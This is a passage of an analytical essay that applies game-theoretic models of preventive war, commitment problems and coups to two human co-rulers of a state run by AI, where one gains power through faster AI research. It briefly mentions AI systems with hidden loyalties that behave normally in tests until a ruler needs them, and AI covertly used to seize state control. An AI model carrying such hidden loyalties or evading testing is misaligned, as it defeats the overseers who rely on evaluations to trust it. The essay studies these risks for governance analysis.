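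One candidate measure is effective compute, the compute used in training adjusted for improvements in software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute was growing more than 30-fold a year in early 2025, which means it was doubling roughly every two and a half months. By comparison, doubling every six months gives fourfold growth in a year, and doubling every month gives about 4,000-fold growth. However, twice the effective compute may well give a ruler less than twice the ability to win a fight.

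### From capability to a chance of winning

Economists who study conflict use contest functions to convert each side's strength into a probability of victory. A common one gives B's relative power as:

B's power = r^m ÷ (1 + r^m)

A's relative power is the rest, 1 ÷ (1 + r^m). The exponent m describes how decisive a capability advantage is. If m is 0, capability makes no difference and each ruler has a 0.5 chance of winning. If m is very large, a ruler who is even slightly more capable almost always wins. If m is 1, the odds of victory equal the capability ratio. A's relative power is then about 0.41 (1 ÷ 2.41) when capability doubles every six months and about 0.11 (1 ÷ 9) when it doubles every month.

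The next table shows how much this depends on m. The lead is three months throughout.

| Capability doubles every | Capability ratio r | A's power if m = 0.5 | A's power if m = 1 | A's power if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 months | 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1 month | 8 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Nobody has measured m for AI, and the only reason to set it to 1 is to simplify the arithmetic. The right value also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Squaring every capability score would also square r, so m would have to be halved to describe the same situation. The value of m would probably also differ between kinds of conflict. A small lead might decide a contest to find and exploit a software flaw before the other side patches it, but m would be lower in a street battle over a ministry building, where numbers and position would count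 for more.

The acceleration METR observed is much smaller than the one in the example. Suppose capability used to double every six months and METR's index is a fair guide to its growth rate. At twice the old pace, capability doubles every three months, and with a three-month lead and m at 1, A's power falls from 0.41 to 0.33. Across METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, A's power is between 0.41 and 0.27. Davidson's estimate for fully automated research, a speed-up of two to three times without further acceleration, puts it between 0.33 and 0.26. For A's power to fall to 0.11, progress has to become six times as fast. That requires the loop to keep accelerating, and Davidson is unsure whether it will.

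A longer lead could have the same effect. If capability doubled every three months and B were nine months ahead, r would also be 8. B might gain that lead by keeping a model private while A relied on a public one.

### Weapons and factories take longer than software

A ruler with a better model still needs some way to use physical force. Cotra thinks a company with sole access to a vast workforce of superintelligent AI could plausibly develop weapons that threaten the US military, and do so quickly, but adds that this depends on how fast AI progress becomes. It also depends on how fast the company can build things.

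AI would speed up some kinds of research far more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Software for breaking into computer networks is in the first group, and B could use it on the day B's AI finished writing it. A new drone would take longer, because B would need prototypes, tests, parts and a factory, and would then have to build enough drones to make a difference.

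Suppose B's AI designs a superior drone in January and B needs a year to produce it in quantity. A's AI is three months behind, so it can design an equivalent in April. A then has nine months to work on a defence before B's drones are ready. If A starts production in April and is as quick as B, A's drones arrive three months after B's. The year of production doesn't shorten B's lead, but it gives A time to prepare. In the contest function, m would stay low during that year because B could not yet turn most of the extra capability into force.

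This protection is weaker in a state whose army already consists of machines. B might be able to take over or disable A's robots, and so skip the slowest step, which is building its own.

A could also catch up without repeating B's research, by stealing B's weights or downloading an open-weight model that is some months behind. A could learn from how B's systems behave, or hire away someone who knows which of B's experiments worked. Knowing that something is possible saves a follower many failed attempts. But copying takes time. If A needs two months to obtain B's latest model and get it running, A is still two months behind. At one doubling a month, r is then 4, and if m is 1, A's power is 0.20. The same delay, including the time it takes to steal a model, puts a follower further behind when progress is faster.

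Some analysts doubt that even a large lead in AI would be decisive. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in 2025 that a state trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have to be almost certain of destroying every weapon the rival could use in reply, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, and that better AI is unlikely to provide that certainty. The argument seems strong for conflicts between nuclear powers, where deterrence could protect a country even if it were far behind in AI.

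It protects a co-ruler much less. A and B live in the same capital and rely on the same power grid, and their guards may run on related software. B may only need to lock A out of the command system and detain one person, rather than destroy an arsenal hidden in the ocean. A would be safer with a personal equivalent of the submarine that B could not reach through a network, such as a military unit under human officers. With such a unit, A's real chances at a capability ratio of 8 could be well above 0.11, but they may be lower than 0.11 if B's model controls every lock and vehicle in the capital.

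## When a fast power shift leaves no acceptable division of the spoils

Suppose A and B both know that A's chance of winning a fight is 0.41 today and will be 0.11 in a year, as in the example of a three-month lead when AI progress becomes six times as fast. The third claim in the chain is that no division of the spoils would be acceptable to both in this case. This is surprising, because a deal would save the part of the spoils that a fight would destroy.

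### A fight wastes what a deal could save

Suppose first that A and B have only one year's spoils to divide. The spoils are worth 1, a fight would destroy a tenth of them, and the winner would take the rest. With a 0.41 chance of winning, A can expect 0.41 × 0.9, or about 0.37, from a fight. B can expect 0.59 × 0.9, or about 0.53. Both therefore do better than fighting under any split that gives A between 0.37 and 0.47. This range is 0.1 wide because a fight would destroy that much.

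Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such splits exist under very broad conditions, which makes it puzzling that rational opponents ever fight. Fearon found essentially two explanations. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have a reason to lie about them. Or the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to fighting. To isolate the commitment problem, we assume that A and B know everything about each other's strength, including how it will change.

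Some spoils, such as the post of commander-in-chief, can't be divided. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that a deal is still possible. A and B could draw lots for the post, with a 41% chance for A and 59% for B. Each would have the same chance of getting it as in a fight, without the losses from fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to give up the post, which is again a commitment problem.

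### Deriving the test

Now suppose that spoils worth 1 arrive every period. A and B can divide the current spoils however they like, but neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can start a fight, which permanently destroys a fraction c of the spoils. The winner takes the rest, now and in the future. A's relative power is a0 now and a1 from the next period on.

The discount factor d is the value a ruler puts on a unit of spoils next period, compared with a unit now. All present and future spoils together are worth 1 + d + d² + ..., which equals 1 ÷ (1 − d).

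If A fights now, A can expect:

a0 × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − d)

If A waits, the most A can receive this period is 1, because there is nothing else to hand over. What A can get afterwards depends on B, who could fight in the next period and expect:

(1 − a1) × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − d)

B will not settle for less than this, so A can get at most the remainder. After discounting the remainder by one period and adding this period's spoils, A's best possible result from waiting is:

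1 + d × [1 − (1 − a1)(1 − c)] ÷ (1 − d)

A prefers to fight if the first of these three amounts is larger than the last. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the test. A and B cannot avoid conflict if:

(1 − c) × [a0 + d(1 − a1)] > 1

In words, what A can seize now and what B can seize later add up to more than there is to share. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved a general version of this result that also covers models of coups and civil wars. In Powell's other explanation of the result, bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows by more than the two sides save by not fighting.

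If A's power stays constant, the left side of the test can never exceed 1, even if A's chance of winning is always 0.11. A ruler that weak may get a poor deal, but has no reason to fight this year to avoid a worse one next year. The danger comes from the change in power, so a very unequal division can be stable.

For very patient rulers, d is close to 1 and the test becomes simpler:

a0 − a1 > c ÷ (1 − c)

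If fighting destroys a tenth of the spoils, a fall of more than about 0.11 in A's power makes conflict unavoidable.

### The three-month lead in numbers

Let a period be one year, with d = 0.95 and c = 0.1. All present and future spoils are worth 20, and a fight would leave 18. The power figures of 0.41 and 0.11 come from the contest function with m = 1, so they and every result calculated from them are illustrative.

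A can expect 0.41 × 18, or about 7.4, from fighting now. If A waits, B can expect 0.89 × 18, or about 16.0, from fighting next year. That leaves at most 4.0 for A, which is worth 3.8 today. Even if B also gives A all of this year's spoils, A gets only 4.8, so A does better by fighting now. The test gives 0.9 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 0.89), or about 1.13, so no division works. If A's power stayed at 0.41, the result would be about 0.87, and an acceptable division would exist.

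With the fall to 0.11, the rulers can avoid conflict only if fighting would destroy more than about 20% of the spoils. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller accelerations in AI progress.

| AI progress compared with the old pace | A's power next year | Test result if c = 0.1 | Share a fight must destroy for a deal to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.41 | 0.87 | No minimum |
| Twice as fast | 0.33 | 0.94 | More than 4% |
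| Three times as fast | 0.26 | 1.00 | More than 10% |
| Six times as fast | 0.11 | 1.13 | More than 20% |

At roughly the acceleration METR measured, an acceptable division still exists. At three times the old pace, which is the top of Davidson's range for fully automated research without further acceleration, the result is almost exactly 1. The mechanism therefore requires faster progress than anyone has observed so far, but not the most extreme assumptions about the research feedback loop.

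The result depends just as much on c, which nobody knows. If B's AI could take over the state by changing a few permissions and arresting one person, a fight might destroy only 2% of the spoils. Doubling the pace would then be enough to cause conflict. If the rulers fought over the data centres with explosives, they could easily destroy more than 20% of what an AI-run state produces, and fear of that loss would make a deal possible. So weapons that allow a takeover with little destruction make this kind of conflict more likely.

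The test may also understate A's reason to fight, because it assumes B will leave A as much as B could possibly be willing to, and B may leave much less. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* analyses a version in which the rising side makes every offer and the declining side can only accept or fight, so the rising side offers just enough to prevent a fight. If B sets the terms in this way, A can expect only about 10% of the spoils once A's power has fallen to 0.11. Under these rules, A would fight this year if its power were going to fall below about 0.37. Even doubling the pace would lead A to fight, because it would take A's power to 0.33.

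### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

Suppose B wants to avoid a fight and offers A all of this year's spoils and 40% of the spoils in every later year. B may sincerely intend to keep this promise. If B keeps it, A gets 8.6 instead of the 7.4 it would get from fighting, and B gets 11.4 instead of 10.6.

Next year, however, keeping the promise would leave B with 60% of the spoils, while a fight would give B about 80% on average. B could also cut A's share from 40% to just over 10% without a fight, because A would be too weak to gain anything by resisting. A therefore has to consider what B, and perhaps B's successor, will want after the shift, and B's sincerity now is only weak evidence of that.

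Even if A gets all of this year's spoils, it needs at least 34% of the later spoils to do as well as it would by fighting. But next year, B would rather fight than leave A more than 20%. B would therefore have a reason to break any promise large enough to satisfy A, so A would have to take the difference of at least 14 percentage points on trust.

But trust could still prevent the fight. If A expects a 40% share when B keeps the promise and 10% when B breaks it, A should accept the offer if B is at least 79% likely to keep the promise permanently. People do sometimes trust old colleagues that much. The model leaves this out because it assumes that B cares only about the size of B's share. If B also cared about honour, friendship or A's safety, B might keep the promise even when breaking it would bring a larger share. A's whole position would depend on that judgement of B's character, though,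 and A could not correct a mistake later.

### Vast spoils that arrive later

A would still have a reason to fight even if advanced AI made future spoils much larger. The extra wealth makes the problem slightly worse, because it raises the value of winning without giving B anything more to offer today. Suppose the spoils are worth 1 this year and 100 in every later year. A fight now would still give A about 37% of everything on average. If A waits, A can have all of this year's spoils, which are now a trivial part of the total, and at most 20% of the rest. The test result rises from 1.13 to 1.17.

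*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong forum post, makes the same point about countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It argues that a country would find a share of the resulting abundance very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war, if the leading country could guarantee that share. Without a credible guarantee, a preventive attack may look better. The post adds that other countries can normally punish a treaty-breaker by cutting trade or military cooperation, but a decisive lead would remove this check. Co-rulers have even less of this protection, since few outsiders would know what they had promised each other.

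The reply is stronger if extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. A ruler who would be content with 1% of an enormous economy has little reason to gamble on getting all of it. Suppose each ruler's satisfaction grows with the square root of income, so that four times the income gives only twice the satisfaction. A would then accept a guaranteed 15% of the spoils rather than fight today. B, even with a 0.89 chance of winning next year, would accept a guaranteed 71%. That leaves up to 29% for A, which is more than the 15% A requires, so an acceptable division now exists.

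But A might not get it. Under the same assumption, once A's power has fallen to 0.11, A would accept as little as 1% of the spoils to avoid a fight. If B sets the terms, B can offer only slightly more than that, so A still has a reason to fight this year. Rulers may also want things that don't lose value to them as they get richer, such as supreme command or safety from arrest. A dislike of risk makes a deal much easier to find, but A still needs some way to make B keep it.

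### Other conflicts with the same cause

Powell shows that the same test explains two other kinds of conflict, which Fearon had treated separately from preventive war. One arises when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A has a 0.47 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.35 chance if B does. If A negotiates, B gets the chance to strike first, and A's chance of winning falls by 0.12 although neither side has become more capable. This power shift just exceeds the limit of 0.11 for patient rulers who would lose a tenth of the spoils in a fight.

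The other kind arises when the two sides bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. If B gives up a strategic area today, B will be weaker in tomorrow's negotiation and may have to give up more. Even so, Fearon found in a later model that the two sides never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The stronger side takes a series of small gains, and the other side never does better by resisting.

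This result changes when a single concession causes a large jump in power. If B's next concession would include the only mountain pass, power would shift suddenly, and B may prefer to fight before giving it up. Powell calculates that when the side with the bargaining power makes the concession, the jump must be at least c ÷ (1 − c) for this to happen, the same limit as before. If co-rulers bargain over the AI itself, chips are more like ordinary land because a ruler can hand them over a few at a time, while model weights are more like the pass because a single copy transfers the whole model.

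Powell also describes a conflict that can occur without a power shift. Deterring an opponent costs money every year, and a fight might end that expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. If A and B together spent 12% of the spoils on guarding against each other, and a fight would destroy only 10%, at least one of them would prefer to attack. Cheap AI guards could reduce this temptation, while an arms race between the guards would increase it.

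### How fast the shift has to be

In the example, A's power falls from 0.41 to 0.11 within a year. Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay. This can happen even though a slower fall gives B more time to make concessions while A is still strong enough to insist on them.

The same arithmetic illustrates why. Suppose A's power falls by 0.10 a year for three years, from 0.41 to 0.11. For each year taken separately, the test gives about 0.95 or 0.96, so a ruler who looked only one year ahead would see no danger. But even if B gave A all the spoils that arrive over the three years and, after that, the largest share B would be willing to leave, the offer would be worth only 6.3 to A today, compared with 7.4 from fighting now. Under the same assumptions, spreading the fall evenly over four years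 also makes conflict unavoidable, but spreading it over five does not.

The delay matters for AI because a feedback loop would probably start slowly. A's power might barely change for two years while the research accelerates, then collapse in the third. A could do well by accepting B's payments for those two years and attacking just before the collapse. Several years of successful power-sharing would therefore be poor evidence that the arrangement was safe.

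It is uncertain how often real power shifts are large enough to cause conflict in this way. Powell suggested in earlier work that differences in economic growth change the military balance too slowly to explain wars, but admitted that realistic numbers are hard to choose for such a simple model. Powell adds that a weakening side can often offset part of the shift by spending more on arms. A could do the same by buying chips, though this may not make up for a three-month lead.

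The best statistical evidence comes from American state legislatures, a very different setting. A party that expects to lose control of a legislature may try to protect its policies first, even if doing so makes government less efficient. Powell cites studies by de Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh which find that Democrats were more likely to impose rules on state agencies when they expected their control to be temporary. This supports the general logic of acting while one still has power. But a legislative majority changes hands under clear rules, and one seat can transfer a great deal of power at once. Powell points out that the sources of such rapid shifts are much less clear where institutions are weak. AI research that speeds itself up could be one source, so the pace of that feedback loop matters more to the argument than the details of the bargaining model.

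### Fighting that stops before one side is destroyed

In the model, the commitment problem ends when one ruler eliminates the other, because nobody is left to bargain with. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that most wars don't end like this. Of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 (64%) stopped short of total military victory. If a commitment problem caused these wars, the fighting must somehow have removed it, and the standard theory doesn't explain how.

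Their own model divides a war into battles, and the sides can negotiate before each one. Each battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse. A side that lays down its arms while the other attacks is much more likely to collapse, so peace requires each side to threaten a costly war in response to a surprise attack. At first this threat is too weak, because there is so much to win and both sides know they will want to settle as soon as they can. As the war consumes their resources, there is less to gain from a surprise attack, until the threat of a few more battles is enough to keep the peace.

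In one numerical example, two equal sides have resources of 30 each and dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle uses up 1 unit of each side's resources and carries an 18% risk that one of them collapses. If both survive twelve battles, they make peace. By then they have used up 24 units between them, twice what the prize is worth. An equal split of the prize would leave each with 24, less than the 30 that either could have kept by conceding the prize at the start. The chance that both survive all twelve battles is only about 9%, so even this war usually ends with one side's collapse.

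The example gives co-rulers little reassurance. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that their results apply to power shifts more broadly, but they derive those results from the advantage of surprise, which shrinks as the prize shrinks. B's growing advantage comes from AI research, which burning down offices or emptying the treasury wouldn't necessarily slow. Two rulers in one capital are also less able than two countries to fight a long series of indecisive battles.

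A limited attack on the source of the shift could work better. Suppose that in the example A could sabotage B's training runs and keep A's own power at 0.41. A would do better this way than by fighting now if the sabotage destroyed less than about a fifth of all present and future spoils. This assumes that the sabotage was certain to work, that it didn't provoke a full fight, and that A then got the largest share B would be willing to leave. A wouldn't need to remove B, so the conflict could be limited to a fire in a data centre, followed by new negotiations between the two. But B could rebuild, and A would then face the same choice again.

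### Paying A in advance

The argument so far assumes that B can pay A only from the current year's spoils. Powell calls this a liquidity constraint and notes that access to capital markets or foreign aid would ease it. In the example, A expects 7.4 from fighting and at most 4.8 from waiting. To prevent a fight, B would have to give A all of this year's spoils plus another 2.6 now.

If B could borrow 2.6 years' worth of spoils abroad and give it to A in advance and irrevocably, the two could avoid the fight, even though A's power would still fall to 0.11. B would gladly do this because it would keep about 12.6 after repaying the loan, compared with 10.6 from fighting today.

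The payment must be something B cannot confiscate after the shift next year, which rules out a palace, a gold reserve or an account in the national bank. The payment also must not help A fight this year. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, each side can use whatever it receives in a settlement to go on fighting, so A could spend B's money on weapons and attack. B would therefore want to pay after A had become weak, while A would want the money before then.

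A foreign bank could hold the money and release it to A after a year of peace. The bank would have to resist pressure from B, who by then would control an exceptionally powerful AI, and the lender would have to trust B to repay the loan. A would also need to be somewhere B could not arrest A and demand the account details. In the safest version of the bargain, A would probably live abroad, which would avoid the fight but end the shared rule.

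## Hidden build-ups, monitoring and the decision to strike first

In the example with the three-month lead, A's power fell from 0.41 to 0.11 because a year went by. In a real government, B would have to cause that shift by ordering the training runs, finding the chips and paying the staff, and it could decide not to. A would see part of this activity and have to guess the rest. Fear of an attack may keep B from building up at all if A can see nearly everything, but if A can see very little, it may attack over a build-up that B never started.

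### Power grabs that allies can only guess at

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who governs with a ruling coalition. The dictator can use the office to take power from the coalition, for instance by putting loyal officers in key posts. The coalition can deter this only by threatening a coup. It sees only a noisy signal of the dictator's actions, so it can suspect a power grab that never happened or miss a large one. Coups are dangerous for the people who attempt them, so the coalition lets some suspicious events pass.

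Two kinds of regime can result. In a contested dictatorship, the coalition can still credibly threaten a coup, so the dictator has to be careful and may lose office anyway. In an established dictatorship, the dictator has gained so much power that the coalition can no longer make that threat credibly.

An invented example shows how much luck matters. Suppose the allies will attempt a coup only if it has at least a 50% chance of success. At first the chance is 70%, and each power grab that goes unpunished lowers it by ten percentage points. After three grabs it is 40%, and the allies give up. If they have a 40% chance of noticing each grab and react at once when they do, the dictator gets away with all three about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). One dictator could therefore face a coup within months while another, equally ambitious, stays safe for decades. Svolik offers the model as an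 explanation of why dictators' time in office varies so much.

AI could improve the dictator's odds by reducing the number of steps. If one secret training run replaced all three grabs, the allies would have only one chance to notice, and the dictator in the example would succeed 60% of the time instead of 22%.

The threat of a coup is serious in practice. Svolik later compiled data on the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds lost power by non-constitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those, or close to half of all the dictators in the data. The median dictator lasted only three and a half years. These figures are good evidence that insiders can often remove a leader, but much weaker evidence about why they do it, because they don't separate coups that aimed to stop a power grab from coups by people who simply wanted the job.

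Dictators can also strike first by eliminating strong rivals. Koga (2013) argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that this may provoke the remaining elites into an immediate coup, but that a dictator who survives the initial danger is safer afterwards because the elites have lost some of their ability to punish the dictator.

### What a council can do, and when it stops working

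Boix and Svolik see councils, parties and legislatures as a partial remedy for secrecy. In their model, the ruler has spoils to share in good years but none in a crisis. The ruler knows which kind of year it is, but the allies know only whether they received a share. Suppose a crisis comes in 10% of years, and the ruler cheats by withholding the allies' share in 10% of good years. An ally who receives nothing should put the chance of cheating at about 47%. Allies who rebelled every time they received nothing would overthrow an honest ruler about as often as a cheat, but if they never rebelled, the ruler could cheat freely.

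Regular meetings ease this problem by giving the allies more information. If the meetings follow fixed rules, the allies can also see when the ruler breaks one, even if they can't see what the ruler is hiding. In an AI-run state, a council could require each ruler to present a monthly ledger of what ran on which chips. If B refused to produce it, A would have a warning long before finding the training run.

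This works only while the allies can do something about what they learn. Boix and Svolik treat a rebellion as a gamble on what other allies will do. Let ρ be the proportion of allies who have to join for it to succeed, b the benefit an ally receives from the ruler, and r the punishment for joining a failed rebellion. An ally who is exactly undecided has no idea how many others will join, so every turnout seems equally likely and the rebellion fails with probability ρ. Staying loyal is then worth ρ × b, and joining is worth the challenger's offer minus ρ × r. The ally joins if:

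challenger's offer > ρ × (b + r)

Suppose half of the allies have to join a challenger for the challenge to succeed, and b and r are both 1. While the ruler pays, an ally will join only for an offer above 1. If the ruler stops paying, b drops to 0 and an offer above 0.5 is enough. A challenger who can offer 0.7 could therefore bring down the ruler only if the ruler stops paying, and this threat keeps the ruler honest. Now suppose the ruler has become so strong that nine tenths of the allies have to join. Even if the ruler pays nothing, the offer has to exceed 0.9, so the same challenger fails. The ruler can then cheat openly, even if the council still meets and its accounts are accurate.

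The ledger is therefore useful to A and B only before the power shift. A could learn from it next year that B's systems now control the army, and by then be unable to respond.

Whether B would ever choose to stop short of that point is the subject of Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*. The ruler in this model gets occasional opportunities to grab power, up to a physical limit set by things like military technology and geography. If the limit is intermediate, the ruler and the opposition can settle on a lower one, which the ruler respects because the opposition would fight over anything more. If the physical limit is extremely high, the ruler can't credibly promise to stop, and the opposition may fight before the ruler gets there. (Sharing also fails when the limit is extremely low.)

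Human soldiers who might refuse an order have probably helped to keep the physical limit low. If so, replacing them with machines could destroy a settlement that had worked for years, even before anyone used the machines to grab power.

Luo also finds that suspicion can be self-fulfilling. If the opposition expects the ruler to take everything, it will fight at the first opportunity, and if the ruler expects a fight anyway, it gains nothing by holding back. Talking can help them escape this trap, but in the model it also makes restraint harder for the ruler, presumably because a ruler who has just grabbed power can talk the opposition out of punishing it.

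### A build-up that everyone can see

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from deliberate military investment, whereas theories of preventive war usually assume they come from economic growth that nobody chose. In the paper's model, if the other side can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the build-up and peace prevails.

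The earlier example of A and B illustrates this. All present and future spoils are worth 20, a fight destroys a tenth of them, and A's power is 0.41. Suppose that if B doesn't build up, they agree on how to divide the spoils and share equally what they save by not fighting. If B does build up and A does nothing, A's power falls to 0.11 next year, and B then gives A the largest share it is willing to give.

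| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| B doesn't build up, and nobody fights | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| A strikes this year | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| B completes a build-up unopposed | 4.2 | 15.8 |

If A sees B begin, A will strike, because striking gives A 7.4 and not striking gives it 4.2. B would then get 10.6, less than the 11.6 it can have by not beginning, so B doesn't begin. With the same numbers, conflict was unavoidable when nobody could stop the shift.

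The result changes if B can hide the build-up. If A strikes only when it has evidence, B gains by building up in secret unless A has at least an 81% chance of finding out in time. Debs and Monteiro conclude that states may be tempted to finish a build-up before their rivals find out, and that rivals who know this may strike without conclusive evidence.

In the example, A does better by striking first once it thinks there is a 24% chance that B is secretly building up, so A could attack while believing that B is probably innocent.

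Imperfect monitoring can still reassure A. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is secretly building up, and A has no way to check, A strikes. If A starts with the same estimate but has inspectors who would catch 60% of build-ups, and they find nothing, the estimate falls to 21% and A waits. But a 60% chance of detection isn't enough to deter B, who may now build up while A is reassured.

These thresholds depend heavily on how destructive a fight would be. If a fight destroyed only 2% of the spoils, A would strike if it saw about a 4% chance that B was secretly building up, and deterring B would take a 96% chance of detection.

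### What a co-ruler could watch for

AI build-ups are currently fairly visible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that countries can probably see and sabotage each other's frontier projects because training frontier models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. Co-rulers would have better access than foreign spies. A could look up B's chip deliveries in customs records or send someone to read B's electricity meters.

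| Kind of build-up | What A might notice | Why A might miss it or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| New data centre | Construction, chip deliveries, a new grid connection | B may rent an existing one instead |
| Large training run | Weeks of heavy electricity use | Running existing models for ordinary work can look similar |
| Better algorithm | Perhaps a research team that stops sharing results | It needs no new building or equipment |
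| Unreleased model | Staff gossip, or sudden good decisions by B | B can use it rarely and keep the circle small |
| Hidden loyalty | Odd behaviour in tests | The systems may behave normally until B needs them |

The signs near the top of the table are easier to watch but may become less informative. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If training a model to a dangerous level takes 100,000 chips today, at that rate it would take about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four, which B could hide among the machines that run a ministry.

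Training the newest models would probably still take a great many chips, because B could use the better algorithms to train larger models. Monitoring chips may therefore still reveal an attempt to get far ahead of everyone. It would be less reliable at revealing attempts to reach a fixed ability, such as breaking into the army's command network, if the army's defences had not improved in the meantime.

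Even the visible signs can cause false alarms. Suppose heavy electricity use accompanies 90% of secret training runs but also occurs in 30% of ordinary quarters, when B's ministries are busy. If A starts with a suspicion of 10%, seeing heavy use in one quarter raises it to 25%. That is just over the threshold at which A strikes in the example, although there is still a 75% chance that B was doing ordinary government work. In that case, B would have good reason to open the site to A's inspectors, unless it was hiding something else there.

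Checks also take time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, even though the company cooperated. If capability doubled every month, B's systems would become almost six times as capable during an inspection of that length, and A would have to decide what to do using outdated information.

Disagreement about the balance of power is dangerous in itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two countries might each go to war expecting to win, one of them unaware that the other had already compromised its computer systems. Co-rulers who share a network seem at least as exposed to this danger. One might order another's arrest without knowing that the police system forwards such orders to the target.

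### Reasons to hold back, for states and for co-rulers

Some people who study AI and war between states expect preventive attacks, while others think them unlikely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that states would answer a rival's bid for dominance with espionage and covert sabotage, and if necessary with attacks on data centres. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place these two works at opposite ends of the range of views.

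The RAND analysis, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, rests on four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger of such an attack is greatest if leaders believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, will quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that the first country to develop it will keep its lead.

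Many leaders don't believe this. Rendall and colleagues, who take the risk of war seriously, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Co-rulers could hardly dismiss AI if it already ran their army, but they could still doubt that the next model would be much better than the last. This doubt might protect B for a while, but probably less than disbelief protects a country today.

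A second reason for restraint is that an attack might not work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The threshold problem applies to co-rulers too, since A would struggle to say which training run justified an attack. But the number of targets matters much less inside one government, where A may need to arrest only one person.

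But arresting B might not be enough. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. B could similarly instruct military AI to free B, or to obey a named deputy, if B failed to check in. A would then have to disable these systems as well as arrest B, and B would want A to know this in advance.

The risks of striking first differ even more between states and co-rulers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They add that leaders might still run the risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A and B don't threaten each other's cities, so the fear of nuclear retaliation mostly disappears. A risks prison or execution if the strike fails, which is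 a strong deterrent for one person, but A may face the same fate by waiting.

Uncertainty can make a first strike more or less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift, and has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the standard models predict. Patell and Guest give a related reason why an American lead in AI might not provoke an attack. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy the rival.

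Suppose A has the same three doubts about B and gives each step a 60% chance, given the earlier ones. The chance that A loses out is then about 22%, just under the 24% at which A strikes in the example. At 70% for each step, the chance is 34%, and A strikes. So doubts about whether AI is decisive make A more patient. Once A is convinced that it is, doubts about what B is hiding make A less patient, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. I think co-rulers who depended on AI every day would have more doubts about what the others were hiding than about whether AI is decisive.

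The RAND paper also concludes that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Among co-rulers, that would make B the attacker if B had the only model of its kind and A was about to steal or copy it. B might remove A before losing the lead, and would have the better weapons for doing so.

To reduce the danger, RAND suggests in a passage quoted by Clark that countries build dispersed, hardened data centres, so that an attack achieves less. This works less well for co-rulers. If B did this, A would be less tempted to strike, but A would also lose the threat that kept B from building up. Two countries with nuclear weapons might accept that because each has another way to deter the other, whereas A might have no other way to deter B.

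### The arrest of Lavrentiy Beria

The Soviet leadership after Stalin's death on 5 March 1953 is one of the closest historical parallels to A and B. Georgy Malenkov, Nikita Khrushchev, Lavrentiy Beria and several others ruled together, with nobody above them. Beria controlled the secret police and had run the nuclear project, the country's most advanced weapons programme, since 1945. McColgan writes in *Stalin is Dead! Examining the Post-Stalin Succession Crisis* that Beria seemed the most likely successor in the first months.

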